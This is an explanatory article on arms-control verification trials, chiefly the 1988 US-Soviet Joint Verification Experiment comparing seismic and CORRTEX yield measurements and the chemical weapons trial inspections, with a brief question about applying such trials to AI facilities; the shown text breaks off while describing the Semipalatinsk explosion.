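# Verification trials before binding commitments: the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, chemical weapons trial inspections, and AI facilities

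## What is a verification trial?

A verification trial is a measurement, data exchange or inspection carried out by consent before any treaty requires it. Governments hold such trials to learn whether a way of checking a rule works, and whether they can tolerate it at their own sites. Most of the trials described here took place between 1988 and 1992. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly measured two nuclear explosions, one in Nevada and one near Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. They also exchanged figures on their chemical weapons. A number of states practised inspections at their own chemical plants while diplomats in Geneva were drafting a global ban on chemical weapons. The treaty limiting nuclear tests entered into force in 1990 and the chemical weapons ban in 1997, though it is harder to say how much the trials helped. The idea may also apply to the facilities where companies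 build and run artificial intelligence (AI).

### Verification and its tools

Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreed rule. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, treats monitoring as one part of verification. Monitoring means collecting information, using instruments or human inspectors. Verification also includes judging from that information whether the party has kept the rule. For example, a seismometer can record the tremor from an underground explosion, but someone still has to decide whether the tremor came from a bomb larger than the treaty allows.

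According to UNIDIR, verification should detect violations early enough for the other parties to respond, deter violations, and let a government that keeps the rule show that it does. Deterrence does not require a perfect system, because a government that plans to cheat cannot be sure how long it will go unnoticed. A cheating state may abuse the third purpose by cooperating with inspectors in order to be found compliant, though UNIDIR considers this relatively rare. A trial is probably more exposed to this abuse than a treaty with firm rights of access, since a host that takes part by consent can choose what not to show.

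Access is usually reciprocal, because each party wants to inspect the others closely and is unlikely to be allowed to unless it accepts equally close inspection itself. The United Nations Disarmament Commission agreed on 16 principles of verification in 1988, the year of the nuclear trial, but they were too general to settle how much access was enough. UNIDIR points out that some of them contradict each other, so negotiators have to trade one off against another. A trial informs those trade-offs by showing how much a given amount of access burdened the host and what the visitors learned from it.

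A state can gather the information from outside the other country or from inside it. National technical means are the satellites, seismometers and other sensors that a state uses to monitor another from outside its borders. A state can use them without the other's permission, though a treaty can protect them from interference. Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) obliges each party not to interfere with the other's. On-site inspection means sending people, often with equipment, to the site. Under the treaty's later protocol, inspectors go to a test site to gather their own data on the conditions of a test and to confirm the data the host has supplied.

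### Signing, ratifying and observing

When a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not bind a state to its terms. By signing, the state expresses its willingness to continue the treaty-making process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. It must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty. The time between signature and ratification allows for domestic approval, which in the United States means a Senate vote.

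Even a ratified treaty has to enter into force. Article 24 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) leaves the date and manner to the treaty itself, and under Article 26 a treaty binds its parties once it is in force. (The Vienna Convention took effect only in 1980 and does not as such govern earlier treaties, but it sets out the vocabulary that governments use.)

A government can comply with a treaty before ratifying it, and ratification does not guarantee compliance. The US and Soviet governments observed the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) for most of its early years without ratifying it. The treaty limits underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield, or energy release, of 150 kilotons (kt) of TNT equivalent. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a short history from the Federation of American Scientists, it did not reach the US Senate until July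 1976. That year, each government separately announced that it would observe the 150 kt limit pending ratification, but neither ratified the treaty for many years.

This kind of observance depended on each side's word and on what the other side's instruments could detect. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, acknowledged that both countries had pledged to observe the treaty but accused the Soviet Union of violating it. Judging that accusation required knowing how well a distant seismometer could measure the size of an explosion, and the two governments disagreed about how to verify the limit.

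### The Conference on Disarmament

The chemical ban came out of a much larger negotiation at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva for arms control talks among many states. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, counted 40 members, including the five nuclear-weapon states. All but China belonged to a Western, a Socialist or a neutral and non-aligned group. Another 28 countries attended the 1989 plenary meetings as observers. The Conference decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block a decision. In 1989 one Arab country used that power to keep Israel out of the committee on chemical weapons.

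From 1984 that committee worked on what delegates called the rolling text, a draft convention updated at the end of each session. The text contained agreed wording and could also include disputed wording in brackets, while footnotes recorded the reservations of particular delegations. None of it was binding. Bernauer shows how much was still open in 1989, when the committee organised its working groups around the major outstanding issues, including verification and the definition of the chemicals that the treaty would cover. A state that had tried out an inspection could therefore bring its experience to Geneva while the inspection rules were still being negotiated.

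### Three kinds of trial

The trials were voluntary but formal. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement before they measured each other's explosions and a memorandum before they exchanged chemical weapons data. But they had not yet accepted a standing duty to let each other check. The trials took three forms, each meant to answer a different question.

**Reciprocal measurement.** In the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site, and both countries measured the yields on site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* traces the idea to a dispute over verification procedures that was delaying ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT). Specialists from both countries' nuclear weapons laboratories came to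 Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to compare their measuring methods on real explosions.

The JVE tested instruments, but the United States also meant it to persuade the Soviet Union to accept the method Washington already preferred. In a statement of 17 August 1988, the White House described that method, CORRTEX, a US technique that measures yield from close to the explosion, as the most accurate available (Reagan Library 1988). It hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX.

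**Bilateral data exchange with visits.** In Wyoming on 23 September 1989, US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a memorandum on chemical weapons. The two governments agreed to describe their stocks to each other, first in general terms and later in detail, and to visit and then inspect each other's sites. The agreement was meant to support the coming global ban, according to FAS's *Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding (Wyoming MOU)*.

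The Wyoming exchange tested declarations rather than instruments. In the JVE, both sides could measure an explosion themselves, but the owner of a chemical stockpile supplies the figure for its size, and inspectors can check that figure only in part. They can count what is at the declared sites much more easily than they can establish that no other sites exist.

In a national trial inspection, a state inspected a plant on its own territory and reported the results to the Conference on Disarmament. The United States held one at a private chemical plant on 21–23 February 1989, and the FAS chronology of chemical and biological weapons policy lists similar exercises by the Soviet Union and other members. The trials were meant to develop procedures for routine inspections, which are scheduled visits to check a site's declaration. The procedures had to give governments the confidence and security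 they demanded without seriously disrupting the civilian chemical industry.

A state could learn a good deal about procedure this way without letting a rival in. But because the rival was absent, the exercise alone gave it little reason to believe the result.

### What "before binding commitments" means

By 1988 both governments had signed the TTBT, which limited nuclear tests to 150 kt, and both professed to observe it. Yet on 14 September, the day of the second JVE explosion, the White House still described the treaty as "unratified" (Reagan Library, 1988). The two governments still lacked a method of verification that both would accept. The chemical plant inspections, by contrast, took place while delegates were still writing the rule itself.

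The Wyoming exchange spanned both situations. The United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged data in December 1989, while negotiators were still drafting the global ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The inspections took place only in 1994, after Russia had taken the Soviet Union's place. By then both countries had signed the CWC but neither had ratified it, which was roughly the TTBT's status in 1988.

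A trial held after the parties have fixed a rule can help them agree on how to check compliance with it. If they are still drafting the rule, what they learn about checking can also change what they agree to prohibit or declare.

### Timeline, 1974–1997

The chemical weapons dates below come mainly from the FAS chronology, and most of the nuclear dates come from FAS and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

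| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 July 1974 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the TTBT in Moscow. |
| 1976 | The treaty's starting date for the limit, 31 March, passes without ratification. During the year each government announces that it will observe 150 kt. |
| March 1980 | The Geneva forum, then called the Committee on Disarmament, sets up a working group on chemical weapons. |
| April 1984 | The United States presents a draft chemical ban with on-site inspection. The rolling text takes its structure from this draft. |
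| August 1987 | The Soviet Union accepts the principle of mandatory challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits at the request of a state that suspects a violation. |
| November 1987 | US-Soviet negotiations on additional verification for the TTBT begin. |
| May 1988 | The two governments sign the agreement on the JVE. |
| 17 August and 14 September 1988 | The JVE explosions take place in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk. |
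| 21–23 February 1989 | The United States holds a trial inspection at a private chemical plant. |
| 23 September 1989 | Baker and Shevardnadze sign the Wyoming memorandum. |
| 29 December 1989 | The two countries exchange general data on their chemical weapons. |
| 1 June 1990 | Presidents Bush and Gorbachev sign a bilateral agreement to cut chemical stocks to no more than 5,000 tons of agent each by the end of 2002. |
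| June 1990 | Negotiators agree on a new verification protocol for the TTBT. |
| 11 December 1990 | The TTBT enters into force. |
| 13 May 1991 | The United States drops its insistence on "anytime-anywhere" challenge inspections. This opens the way to managed access, under which a host may shield secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. |
| 3 September 1992 | The Conference on Disarmament agrees on the CWC. |
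| 13 January 1993 | The CWC opens for signature, and 130 states sign. |
| 1994 | The United States and Russia carry out five inspections each under the Wyoming memorandum. |
| 31 October 1996 | Hungary deposits the 65th ratification of the CWC, which starts a 180-day countdown. |
| 24 April 1997 | The US Senate approves ratification by 74 votes to 26. |
| 29 April 1997 | The CWC enters into force. |

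### The question about AI facilities

An AI facility is a data centre or laboratory where a company or government trains or runs AI models. Three terms describe things an inspector might want to check there, or the owner might want to protect.

Compute is the processing that AI chips do, measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The amount available at a site depends on the number and speed of its chips and how long they run.

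A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. A large one can use thousands of chips for weeks or months.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so an inspector with unrestricted access to a facility's computers could leave with a copy of its most valuable product.

The question is whether voluntary trial inspections of AI facilities could build trust, as the earlier trials are supposed to have done. For a trial to do this, visitors would have to enter with consent, confirm something useful about the compute or the training runs, and leave without the model weights. The governments and companies involved would then have to be more willing than before to accept the same checks as an obligation.

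## Why was the size of a nuclear test hard to agree on?

Seismic stations all over the world can detect a 150 kt underground explosion, and seismologists can readily identify it as an explosion. Telling whether its yield was 150 kt or 200 kt is much harder, and compliance with the TTBT depended on that difference. Yield can't be measured directly, so an analyst has to measure the explosion's effect on the rock and calculate the energy from that. In the 1980s the United States wanted to take that measurement a few metres from the bomb, while the Soviet Union favoured methods that work from thousands of kilometres away.

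### The seismic method

Close to a nuclear explosion, the rock flows like a liquid. Farther out, the shock weakens into ordinary ground waves, which typically carry less than 5% of the energy but can cross continents. The seismic method estimates the explosion's yield from these waves.

In the 1970s American analysts relied on P waves, the compression waves that reach a station first. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe the procedure. The analyst takes the largest swing in the first few seconds of the P wave, divides it by the wave's period, takes the logarithm and corrects for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude, and each extra unit of magnitude means a wave ten times larger. A simple equation then links magnitude to yield in kilotons:

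magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

Analysts find the constants a and b from past explosions of known yield, but a depends on the rock around the bomb and on the state of the Earth beneath the test site. For the larger explosions in Nevada, *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) uses constants that work out to a = 3.96 and b = 0.80. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives a = 4.48 and b = 0.79 for Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk test site where the largest Soviet tests after 1976 took place.

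Suppose a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.2, as the largest ones at Semipalatinsk did in the years after the limit began.

- With the Nevada constants, log(yield) = (6.2 − 3.96) / 0.80 = 2.80, which gives about 630 kt.
- With the Shagan River constants, log(yield) = (6.2 − 4.48) / 0.79 = 2.18, which gives about 150 kt.

So the same wave could mean a test at four times the legal limit or a test right at the limit.

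A Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan produces stronger P waves at distant seismic stations than an American explosion of the same yield in Nevada. The upper mantle, the layer below the Earth's crust, is unusually hot under Nevada, and hot rock absorbs P waves. Kazakhstan sits on older, cooler rock that lets them through. The United States had already seen this effect in its own tests. In 1965 it set off an 80 kt explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the formula used for Nevada tests gave a yield of 300 kt.

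### The bias and the violation charges

Seismologists call this difference between test sites the magnitude bias. Evernden and Marsh estimated it partly from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface. These waves lose little strength in the hot rock under Nevada, so a single formula converts them to yield for hard rock anywhere. For 33 Soviet tests, yields calculated from P waves with the Nevada constants were three to four times larger than those calculated from Rayleigh waves. Hot rock also delays P waves, and Evernden and Marsh used arrival times to estimate a bias of 0.45 magnitude units at Semipalatinsk. Sykes gives 0.3 to 0.4 for explosions in the same type of rock, and 0.4 to 0.5 overall because most American tests took place in softer rock.

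The US government was slow to accept this. Defense Department researchers had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s, but according to Evernden and Marsh the government rejected their conclusions until 1977 and then applied a correction of only 0.2. Van der Vink and Paine trace the low figure to the scientific review panel of the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which operates the American monitoring network. The panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended about half the correction that the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The smaller correction made false alarms more likely, since in the Nevada formula a correction of 0.2 gives twice the estimated yield that a correction of 0.45 does.

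Seismologists who accepted the bias still disagreed by a few tens of kilotons. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River Test Site*, split the test site into three parts and used slightly different constants for each. They could compare Soviet tests with one another very precisely, but they needed at least one known yield to convert the comparisons to kilotons. They had only a crater-forming blast of January 1965, which they estimated at 111 kt from its crater size and the bomb's depth. If that estimate was 10% too low, every other yield they calculated was also 10% too low.

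| How an analyst reads a magnitude of 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | about 630 kt |
| Nevada formula, correction of 0.2 | about 355 kt |
| Nevada formula, correction of 0.45 | about 175 kt |
| Sykes, formula for Shagan River | about 150 kt |
| Ringdal and Marshall, formula for south-western Shagan River | about 180 kt |

(The US government kept its own constants secret, so the second row shows the size of the effect rather than an official estimate.)

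The Air Force centre began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150 kt limit as soon as the two countries started to observe it in April 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claim. From 1981 the executive branch made the accusation openly and repeatedly, calling Soviet violations "likely". The director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was still making it to Congress in June 1988, two months before the first JVE explosion.

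The evidence that the Soviet Union had cheated was weak, but cheating could not be ruled out completely. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh got an average of about 175 kt for the largest Soviet tests since 1978. They suspected small errors in the formula or the rock data, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kt instead of 150 kt. Van der Vink and Paine report that with the best estimate of the bias, all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected from explosions of 150 kt or less. Neither pair was neutral, since Evernden had done some of the early research that the government rejected, and Paine worked for an organisation that was running its own seismic project with the Soviets. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had also concluded internally that there was no evidence of Soviet cheating.

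The TTBT's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct testing area. Each side could then have calibrated its method, meaning adjusted it using tests whose yields were known. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which senators held up because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. The delay kept the United States from getting the data that would have improved its measurements. The two governments exchanged such data in June 1988.

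### What a factor of two means

An error in the bias pushes every estimate from a test site in the same direction. Each estimate also contains random error, and officials expressed the combined uncertainty as a single factor. 95% of estimates fall between the true yield divided by this factor and the true yield multiplied by it. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) reports that the State Department put the factor for its seismic method at 2. For a 150 kt test, 95% of estimates would therefore fall between 75 kt and 300 kt.

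Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt might have a yield as high as 300 kt. Exploiting that uncertainty to cheat would have been risky, because a 300 kt test would have only one chance in 40 of registering at 150 kt or below and would be just as likely to register above 600 kt. Lamb puts the chance of getting away with two such tests at one in 1,600, but this holds only if the errors are independent. A wrong bias correction would affect both estimates alike, so calibration mattered more than random scatter.

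The scatter was also easier to reduce, because analysts could combine independent methods. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so two methods with a factor of 2 give 1.6 together, and three give 1.5. Besides P waves and Rayleigh waves, analysts could use Lg waves, which travel trapped in the Earth's upper crust. According to van der Vink and Paine, the government had not formally adopted combined measurements, so policy-makers kept hearing the figure of 2.

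### How CORRTEX works

CORRTEX is a hydrodynamic method, which means it measures the explosion in its first few thousandths of a second, while the rock near the bomb still behaves as a fluid. Lamb describes the sequence.

1. The host drills a vertical shaft, typically about 650 m deep for a test near 150 kt, and lowers the bomb into it in a canister. A drilling crew sinks a second, slightly deeper shaft beside it. This is the satellite hole, and its bottom should be no more than about 10 m from the centre of the explosion.
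2. Technicians lower a coaxial cable into the satellite hole. A recorder at the surface sends an electrical pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds.
3. The bomb explodes, and the shock front spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up. Each pulse bounces back from the crushed point, and its travel time shows how much cable is left. The position of the crushed point is accurate to about 5 cm.
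4. Analysts convert cable length into the radius of the shock front with Pythagoras's theorem. If the cable hangs a distance d to the side of the bomb and the front has climbed a height h along it, the radius is √(d² + h²).
5. They fit a formula to the record of radius against time, and the best fit gives the yield.

The yield shows in the radius because a stronger shock moves faster. For some rocks Lamb gives a simple relation:

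D = A + Bu

Here D is the speed of the shock front, u is the speed of the rock particles just behind it, and A and B are constants of the rock. In granite, A is 2.80 km/s and B is 1.45. In wet tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, A is 1.45 km/s and B is 1.62. At a given distance, a bigger bomb throws the particles outward faster, so its shock front travels faster. But the rock also affects the speed, so an analyst who knows nothing about the rock could mistake a difference in rock for a difference in yield.

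The Reagan administration's answer was to use a short stretch of the record in which the rock seemed to matter little. For a 150 kt explosion it runs from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds after detonation, while the front moves from 11 m to 24 m. Analysts fit this stretch with an equation known as the Los Alamos Formula:

R = a W^(1/3) (t / W^(1/3))^b

R is the radius in metres, t is the time in milliseconds and W is the yield in kilotons. Lamb uses a = 6.29 and b = 0.475, which are unrelated to the seismic constants a and b. The right stretch of data depends on the yield, which is what the analyst wants to find, so the analyst starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the guessed and calculated yields agree.

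One millisecond after detonation, the formula puts the shock front of a 100 kt explosion at 14.1 m and that of a 150 kt explosion at 15.1 m. A one-metre error in the distance from bomb to cable therefore shifts the estimate by about 50 kt, so surveyors have to map both holes carefully with laser or gyroscopic equipment. If the cable wanders inside its hole and nobody allows for it, the shock seems to travel too fast and the estimated yield is too high.

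The formula is also empirical. Scientists fitted it to past explosions, mostly in silicate rocks and almost all in Nevada, and had no good explanation of why the radius depended so little on the rock there. In other rocks, the type of rock can affect the radius considerably. Lamb applied the formula to a small explosion in alluvium, the loose sediment common at the Nevada site, and got about 60% of the true yield. The bomb's canister can also distort the estimate. In a long canister the shock can start out as a cylinder instead of a sphere, and van der Vink and Paine report that a device at one end of its canister can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four.

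### How accurate was each method?

Lamb collected the uncertainty factors that different authorities gave for tests near the limit. The ranges in the last column follow from them.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range holding 95% of estimates for a 150 kt test |
|---|---|---|
| Official US seismic method | 2 | 75–300 kt |
| Best seismic methods, stations outside the Soviet Union, test site not calibrated | 1.5–1.6 | 94–240 kt (at 1.6) |
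| Best seismic methods, test site calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |
| CORRTEX at Shagan River, tests above 50 kt | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |

The accuracy claimed for CORRTEX at Soviet sites was a forecast, because no American had yet used the method there. For tests above 50 kt in Nevada rock, the State Department claimed that CORRTEX agreed to within 15% with radiochemical measurements, which use the debris of the explosion. It allowed a wider margin for Soviet sites. About 100 American tests had included a CORRTEX cable in the bomb's shaft, but according to van der Vink and Paine, the forecast for Soviet sites was based on only four experiments with a satellite hole, drilled near the shaft. All the CORRTEX data were still classified when Lamb wrote, and he knew of no systematic review of the method's accuracy. Some scientists familiar with the method thought its true uncertainty could be somewhat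 larger than claimed.

Officials also told Congress that CORRTEX was a "direct" measurement and seismology was not. Lamb disagreed. In both methods, a signal from the explosion passes through rock to a sensor some distance away, so it matters how well the analyst understands the rock.

With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a test of 164 kt would have one chance in four of appearing to comply with the 150 kt limit. With a factor of 2, a test of about 190 kt would have the same chance. All the drilling and travelling would therefore have lowered the yield that could pass at those odds by about 26 kt. Better instruments could not remove every apparent violation, because half of all unbiased estimates of a test of exactly 150 kt will be above the limit. Both governments knew that designers cannot always predict a yield exactly, and an understanding attached to the treaty allowed for one or two slight,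 unintended breaches a year. Lamb asked whether anyone had worked out what precision the treaty required, or whether the administration had just adopted the best figure it thought CORRTEX could reach.

His comparison also weakens the case for using CORRTEX at every large test. CORRTEX was better than the best seismic methods only while the Soviet site was uncalibrated, and a few on-site measurements could fix that. Later work supports this. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many past explosions at Semipalatinsk. Van der Vink and Paine compared four of them with estimates from Lg waves recorded in Norway, and all four agreed within a factor of 1.3. Four is a small sample, and the yields came from the Soviet Union itself. But Sykes, whose Shagan River formula draws on those yields, also fitted a version without them. The two versions differed very little, and the three largest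 Soviet yields fell very close to the second. He concluded that for large explosions there, seismology was at least as good as CORRTEX and often better.

### What the host had to accept

A seismic station can measure a test from another continent, but CORRTEX requires foreigners at the test site. Lamb expected them to stay for about ten weeks per test, since drilling the holes and installing the bomb takes eight to ten weeks. During that time they could watch the preparations. They would also have to examine the outside of the canister to check that its shape would not distort the reading, and for some experimental weapons that shape could reveal part of the design.

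Besides the shock, the cable tends to pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and a detailed record of the pulse would reveal sensitive information about the bomb's design and performance. The Americans had built their recorder not to capture this information. A host could demand the same of the visitors' equipment and have it placed inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals.

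Accurate readings also required limits on the size of canisters and the placement of cables and other equipment, so the monitoring rules would restrict the host's weapons research. The American laboratories studied these limits and found them manageable for the tests planned over the next several years. The US government also decided it could tolerate Soviet personnel in Nevada.

### What Washington and Moscow wanted

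The Reagan administration had pressed for routine use of CORRTEX since 1983. It argued that seismic estimates from abroad were not accurate enough for "effective verification", and that CORRTEX would be accurate enough without exposing weapon secrets. Defense Department witnesses said that most Soviet intercontinental missile warheads by then had yields of about 500 kt, so an illegal test at 300 to 450 kt could help the Soviet Union improve them. The administration regarded ratifying the TTBT with better verification as the necessary first step, and opposed further limits on testing as contrary to the national interest.

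Critics suspected that delay was the real aim. CORRTEX needs a hole beside the bomb and weeks of notice, so it cannot detect a secret test and is useless for monitoring a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials welcomed this limitation because time spent on CORRTEX held off demands for such a ban. Van der Vink and Paine quote him and similar private remarks by White House officials to *Scientific American*. These statements are good evidence that some officials wanted delay, but they do not show that everyone who worried about accuracy was pretending.

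The Soviet Union wanted to end nuclear testing. It suspended its own tests in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The United States declined, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. Verifying a complete ban requires determining whether an explosion took place, and seismometers can help do this even when no one announces a test. When testing talks began in summer 1986, the Soviet side reportedly pressed for negotiations on a full ban and emphasised seismic methods, while the Americans asked for CORRTEX. Soviet scientists were familiar with the technique, as they used similar shock-wave sensors to estimate the yields of their own tests.

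The Soviet Union's reasons for later accepting CORRTEX are less clear. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that negotiators had wished "not to offend" Washington while seeking agreements on strategic and conventional forces. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapon designers, who were under pressure at home to stop testing, welcomed the detour as much as their American counterparts did.

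### The private seismic stations

The quickest way to settle the seismic argument was to put instruments near the Soviet test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to do so. The partners installed three temporary stations around the site in Kazakhstan. Under a second agreement in June 1987 they moved the three stations and planned two more. Evernden and Marsh hoped the project would use the stations to record distant earthquakes or explosions, which would measure the bias directly.

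Soviet scientists made the return visit in April 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* reports that a Soviet delegation of 15 used its own equipment in the desert west of the Nevada Test Site to record three chemical explosions of 10 to 15 tons. The scientists wanted to know how far high-frequency waves travel, because these waves help to distinguish a small nuclear test from an earthquake or a mining blast. In Kazakhstan they had detected such waves at least 400 miles away. In the fractured rock of Nevada the limit was about 250 miles, so a complete test ban would be harder for the Soviet Union to monitor in the United States than for the United States to monitor in the Soviet Union. The blasts were far too small to show much about how to measure a yield near 150 kt.

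The project did show that Moscow would admit foreign instruments without a treaty. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger programme of stations with the Soviet Academy. The Reagan administration kept its distance from the NRDC's work, and participants complained that visas for the Soviet scientists had taken nearly a year and that officials showed little interest in the results. In 1987 the White House had turned down a proposal from members of Congress for 12 government stations on Soviet soil. It told a House committee in June 1988 that comparing data from such stations with CORRTEX would serve "no practical purpose", and complained in the same testimony that there was too little data to support the seismologists' claims.

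There was still no test at Shagan River whose yield both governments would accept. Without one, the Americans could not show that CORRTEX worked in Soviet rock, and seismologists could not set the constants in their formula with much confidence. Lamb pointed out that one or a few explosions measured with CORRTEX could calibrate the seismic method, which would then work without visitors at later tests. In April 1987, the Soviet Union had proposed experiments at both countries' test sites to compare the two methods, and the governments took up the idea in the JVE.

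## What was measured in Nevada and Semipalatinsk in 1988?

On 17 August 1988 the United States exploded a nuclear charge underground in Nevada, and visiting Soviet scientists measured its yield with their own instruments. Four weeks later the Soviet Union exploded a charge near Semipalatinsk for the Americans to measure. The Joint Verification Experiment was supposed to compare CORRTEX, the technique the United States wanted, with the seismic method the Soviet Union preferred. Judging the two methods required knowing the true yield of each explosion, but the governments had dropped the part of the original plan that would have provided it.

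### The plan to exchange bombs

The Soviet proposal of April 1987 went further than the experiment that followed. According to Lamb, the Soviet Union suggested that each side supply the nuclear device to be exploded at the other's test site.

The people who build a bomb can calculate roughly how powerful it will be. American scientists would therefore have taken a charge of known design to Kazakhstan, set it off in Soviet rock and measured it with both CORRTEX and distant seismometers. If they had expected 140 kt and the seismometers had given 200 kt, most of the difference would probably have come from the seismic formula, which the Americans could then have corrected. The explosion would also have tested CORRTEX in rock where no American had yet used it.

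The governments dropped the proposed exchange of nuclear devices, and each exploded its own at its own site. Secrecy was probably an obstacle, since each side would have had to send a working device to its rival's territory.

As a result, each side had independent knowledge of the yield only at its own test site, where it needed that knowledge least. The Americans knew the design of the Nevada charge and could analyse its radioactive debris, but they already understood Nevada's rock from long experience. They had doubts about Semipalatinsk, where they had to measure a Soviet device of unknown yield.

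The negotiators filled the gap by agreeing to treat one hydrodynamic reading as the yield for the experiment. The reading would come from the cable in the emplacement hole, the shaft that holds the bomb, rather than the cable in the satellite hole beside it. This choice was reasonable because American scientists had far more experience with cables in the emplacement hole, but it made one of the competing methods the standard for judging the other. If the chosen cable gave 130 kt and the seismometers gave 115 kt, the whole 15 kt difference would count as seismic error.

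The satellite cable could reveal some mistakes, such as a badly surveyed hole, but not an error that affected both cables equally. Such an error was possible because both cables ran through nearly the same rock, and the Americans would normally interpret both with the same formula.

### From the Washington summit to the Moscow summit

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to design and conduct the JVE at their Washington summit in December 1987. On 9 December their foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, issued a statement on how to proceed. In a statement of 14 September 1988, published by the Reagan Library, the White House described the JVE as the result of "a U.S. initiative". That is hard to reconcile with Lamb's account of the Soviet suggestion eight months before the summit. But Washington had been pressing the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX since 1983, so each government could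 claim part of the idea.

Twenty nuclear testing experts from each country visited the other's test site in January 1988 to learn how the hosts conducted a test and to gather what they needed to design the experiment. Drilling began in March, more than two months before the governments signed an agreement.

Shultz and Shevardnadze signed it at the Moscow summit. Lamb and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* both give the date as 31 May, while a photograph caption from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives 30 May. With its annex, the agreement ran to 105 single-spaced pages. Lamb describes the measurements it allowed each side to make of each explosion:

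- hydrodynamic measurements, with cables in both the emplacement hole and the satellite hole;
- seismic measurements from five designated stations of each country, thousands of kilometres from the explosion;
- any further measurements from its national seismic network.

The Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* reported that the yields had to be between 100 and 150 kt. Its article appears in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a US government collection of translated foreign press reports. This range kept both explosions within the treaty limit but close enough to test the methods where accuracy mattered most.

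On 28 June the two governments exchanged data on past tests. Each supplied its five designated stations' records of five of its own high-yield explosions from 1978 to 1987, with the yields and information about the rock. Analysts could use these yields to calibrate the seismic formula for the other side's test site.

But the country that conducted the tests had reported the yields itself. If it had broken the limit, it could have understated all five, and a formula fitted to them would then understate later tests too. If the formula and the American cables gave about the same yield for the JVE's Soviet explosion, the Soviet Union had probably reported the earlier yields honestly. A single explosion could reveal only a large understatement, because the two methods could easily differ by 20% or 30% even with honest data.

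### The visitors and their instruments

The visitors stayed for months. In June the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported 33 Soviet nuclear scientists in Nevada and 34 American technicians at the Soviet site. Six of the Soviet scientists had already been in Nevada during three earlier American tests that year. *Izvestiya* reported that an American group had been working at Semipalatinsk since April, and by the day of the explosion the American delegation had 46 experts. Lamb had expected routine monitoring to take about ten weeks per test. The JVE suggests that he was not exaggerating, although a first attempt takes longer.

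The heavy equipment travelled separately. The Soviet instruments reached the United States on 14 June aboard an An-124, a very large cargo aircraft, and the American instruments arrived at Semipalatinsk in July.

| | Nevada, 17 August (code name Kearsarge) | Semipalatinsk, 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | American | Soviet |
| Visitors' cables | Soviet cables in both holes | American cables in both holes |
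| Visitors' seismic records from within the host country | Soviet Union used stations from the private NRDC project | US government chose not to collect any |
| Visitors' seismic records from abroad | Soviet national network | US national network |

As the third row shows, the United States decided not to use the seismic stations already running near Semipalatinsk, an odd gap in an experiment meant to compare methods. Stations a few hundred kilometres from an explosion can record waves that are weak or absent farther away. Lamb attributes the decision to Washington's strong advocacy of hydrodynamic methods. He expected that the private stations might record the explosion anyway, and that the US government could then probably obtain the data. But the official American comparison would still be between CORRTEX, with two cables a few metres from the bomb, and seismic measurements made without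 the best available stations.

The Soviet press reported that the charge at the site near Semipalatinsk lay 642 m down and that cables ran to recorders in trailers 1 km away. It also reported that officials and journalists watching from 4 km away felt the ground jolt.

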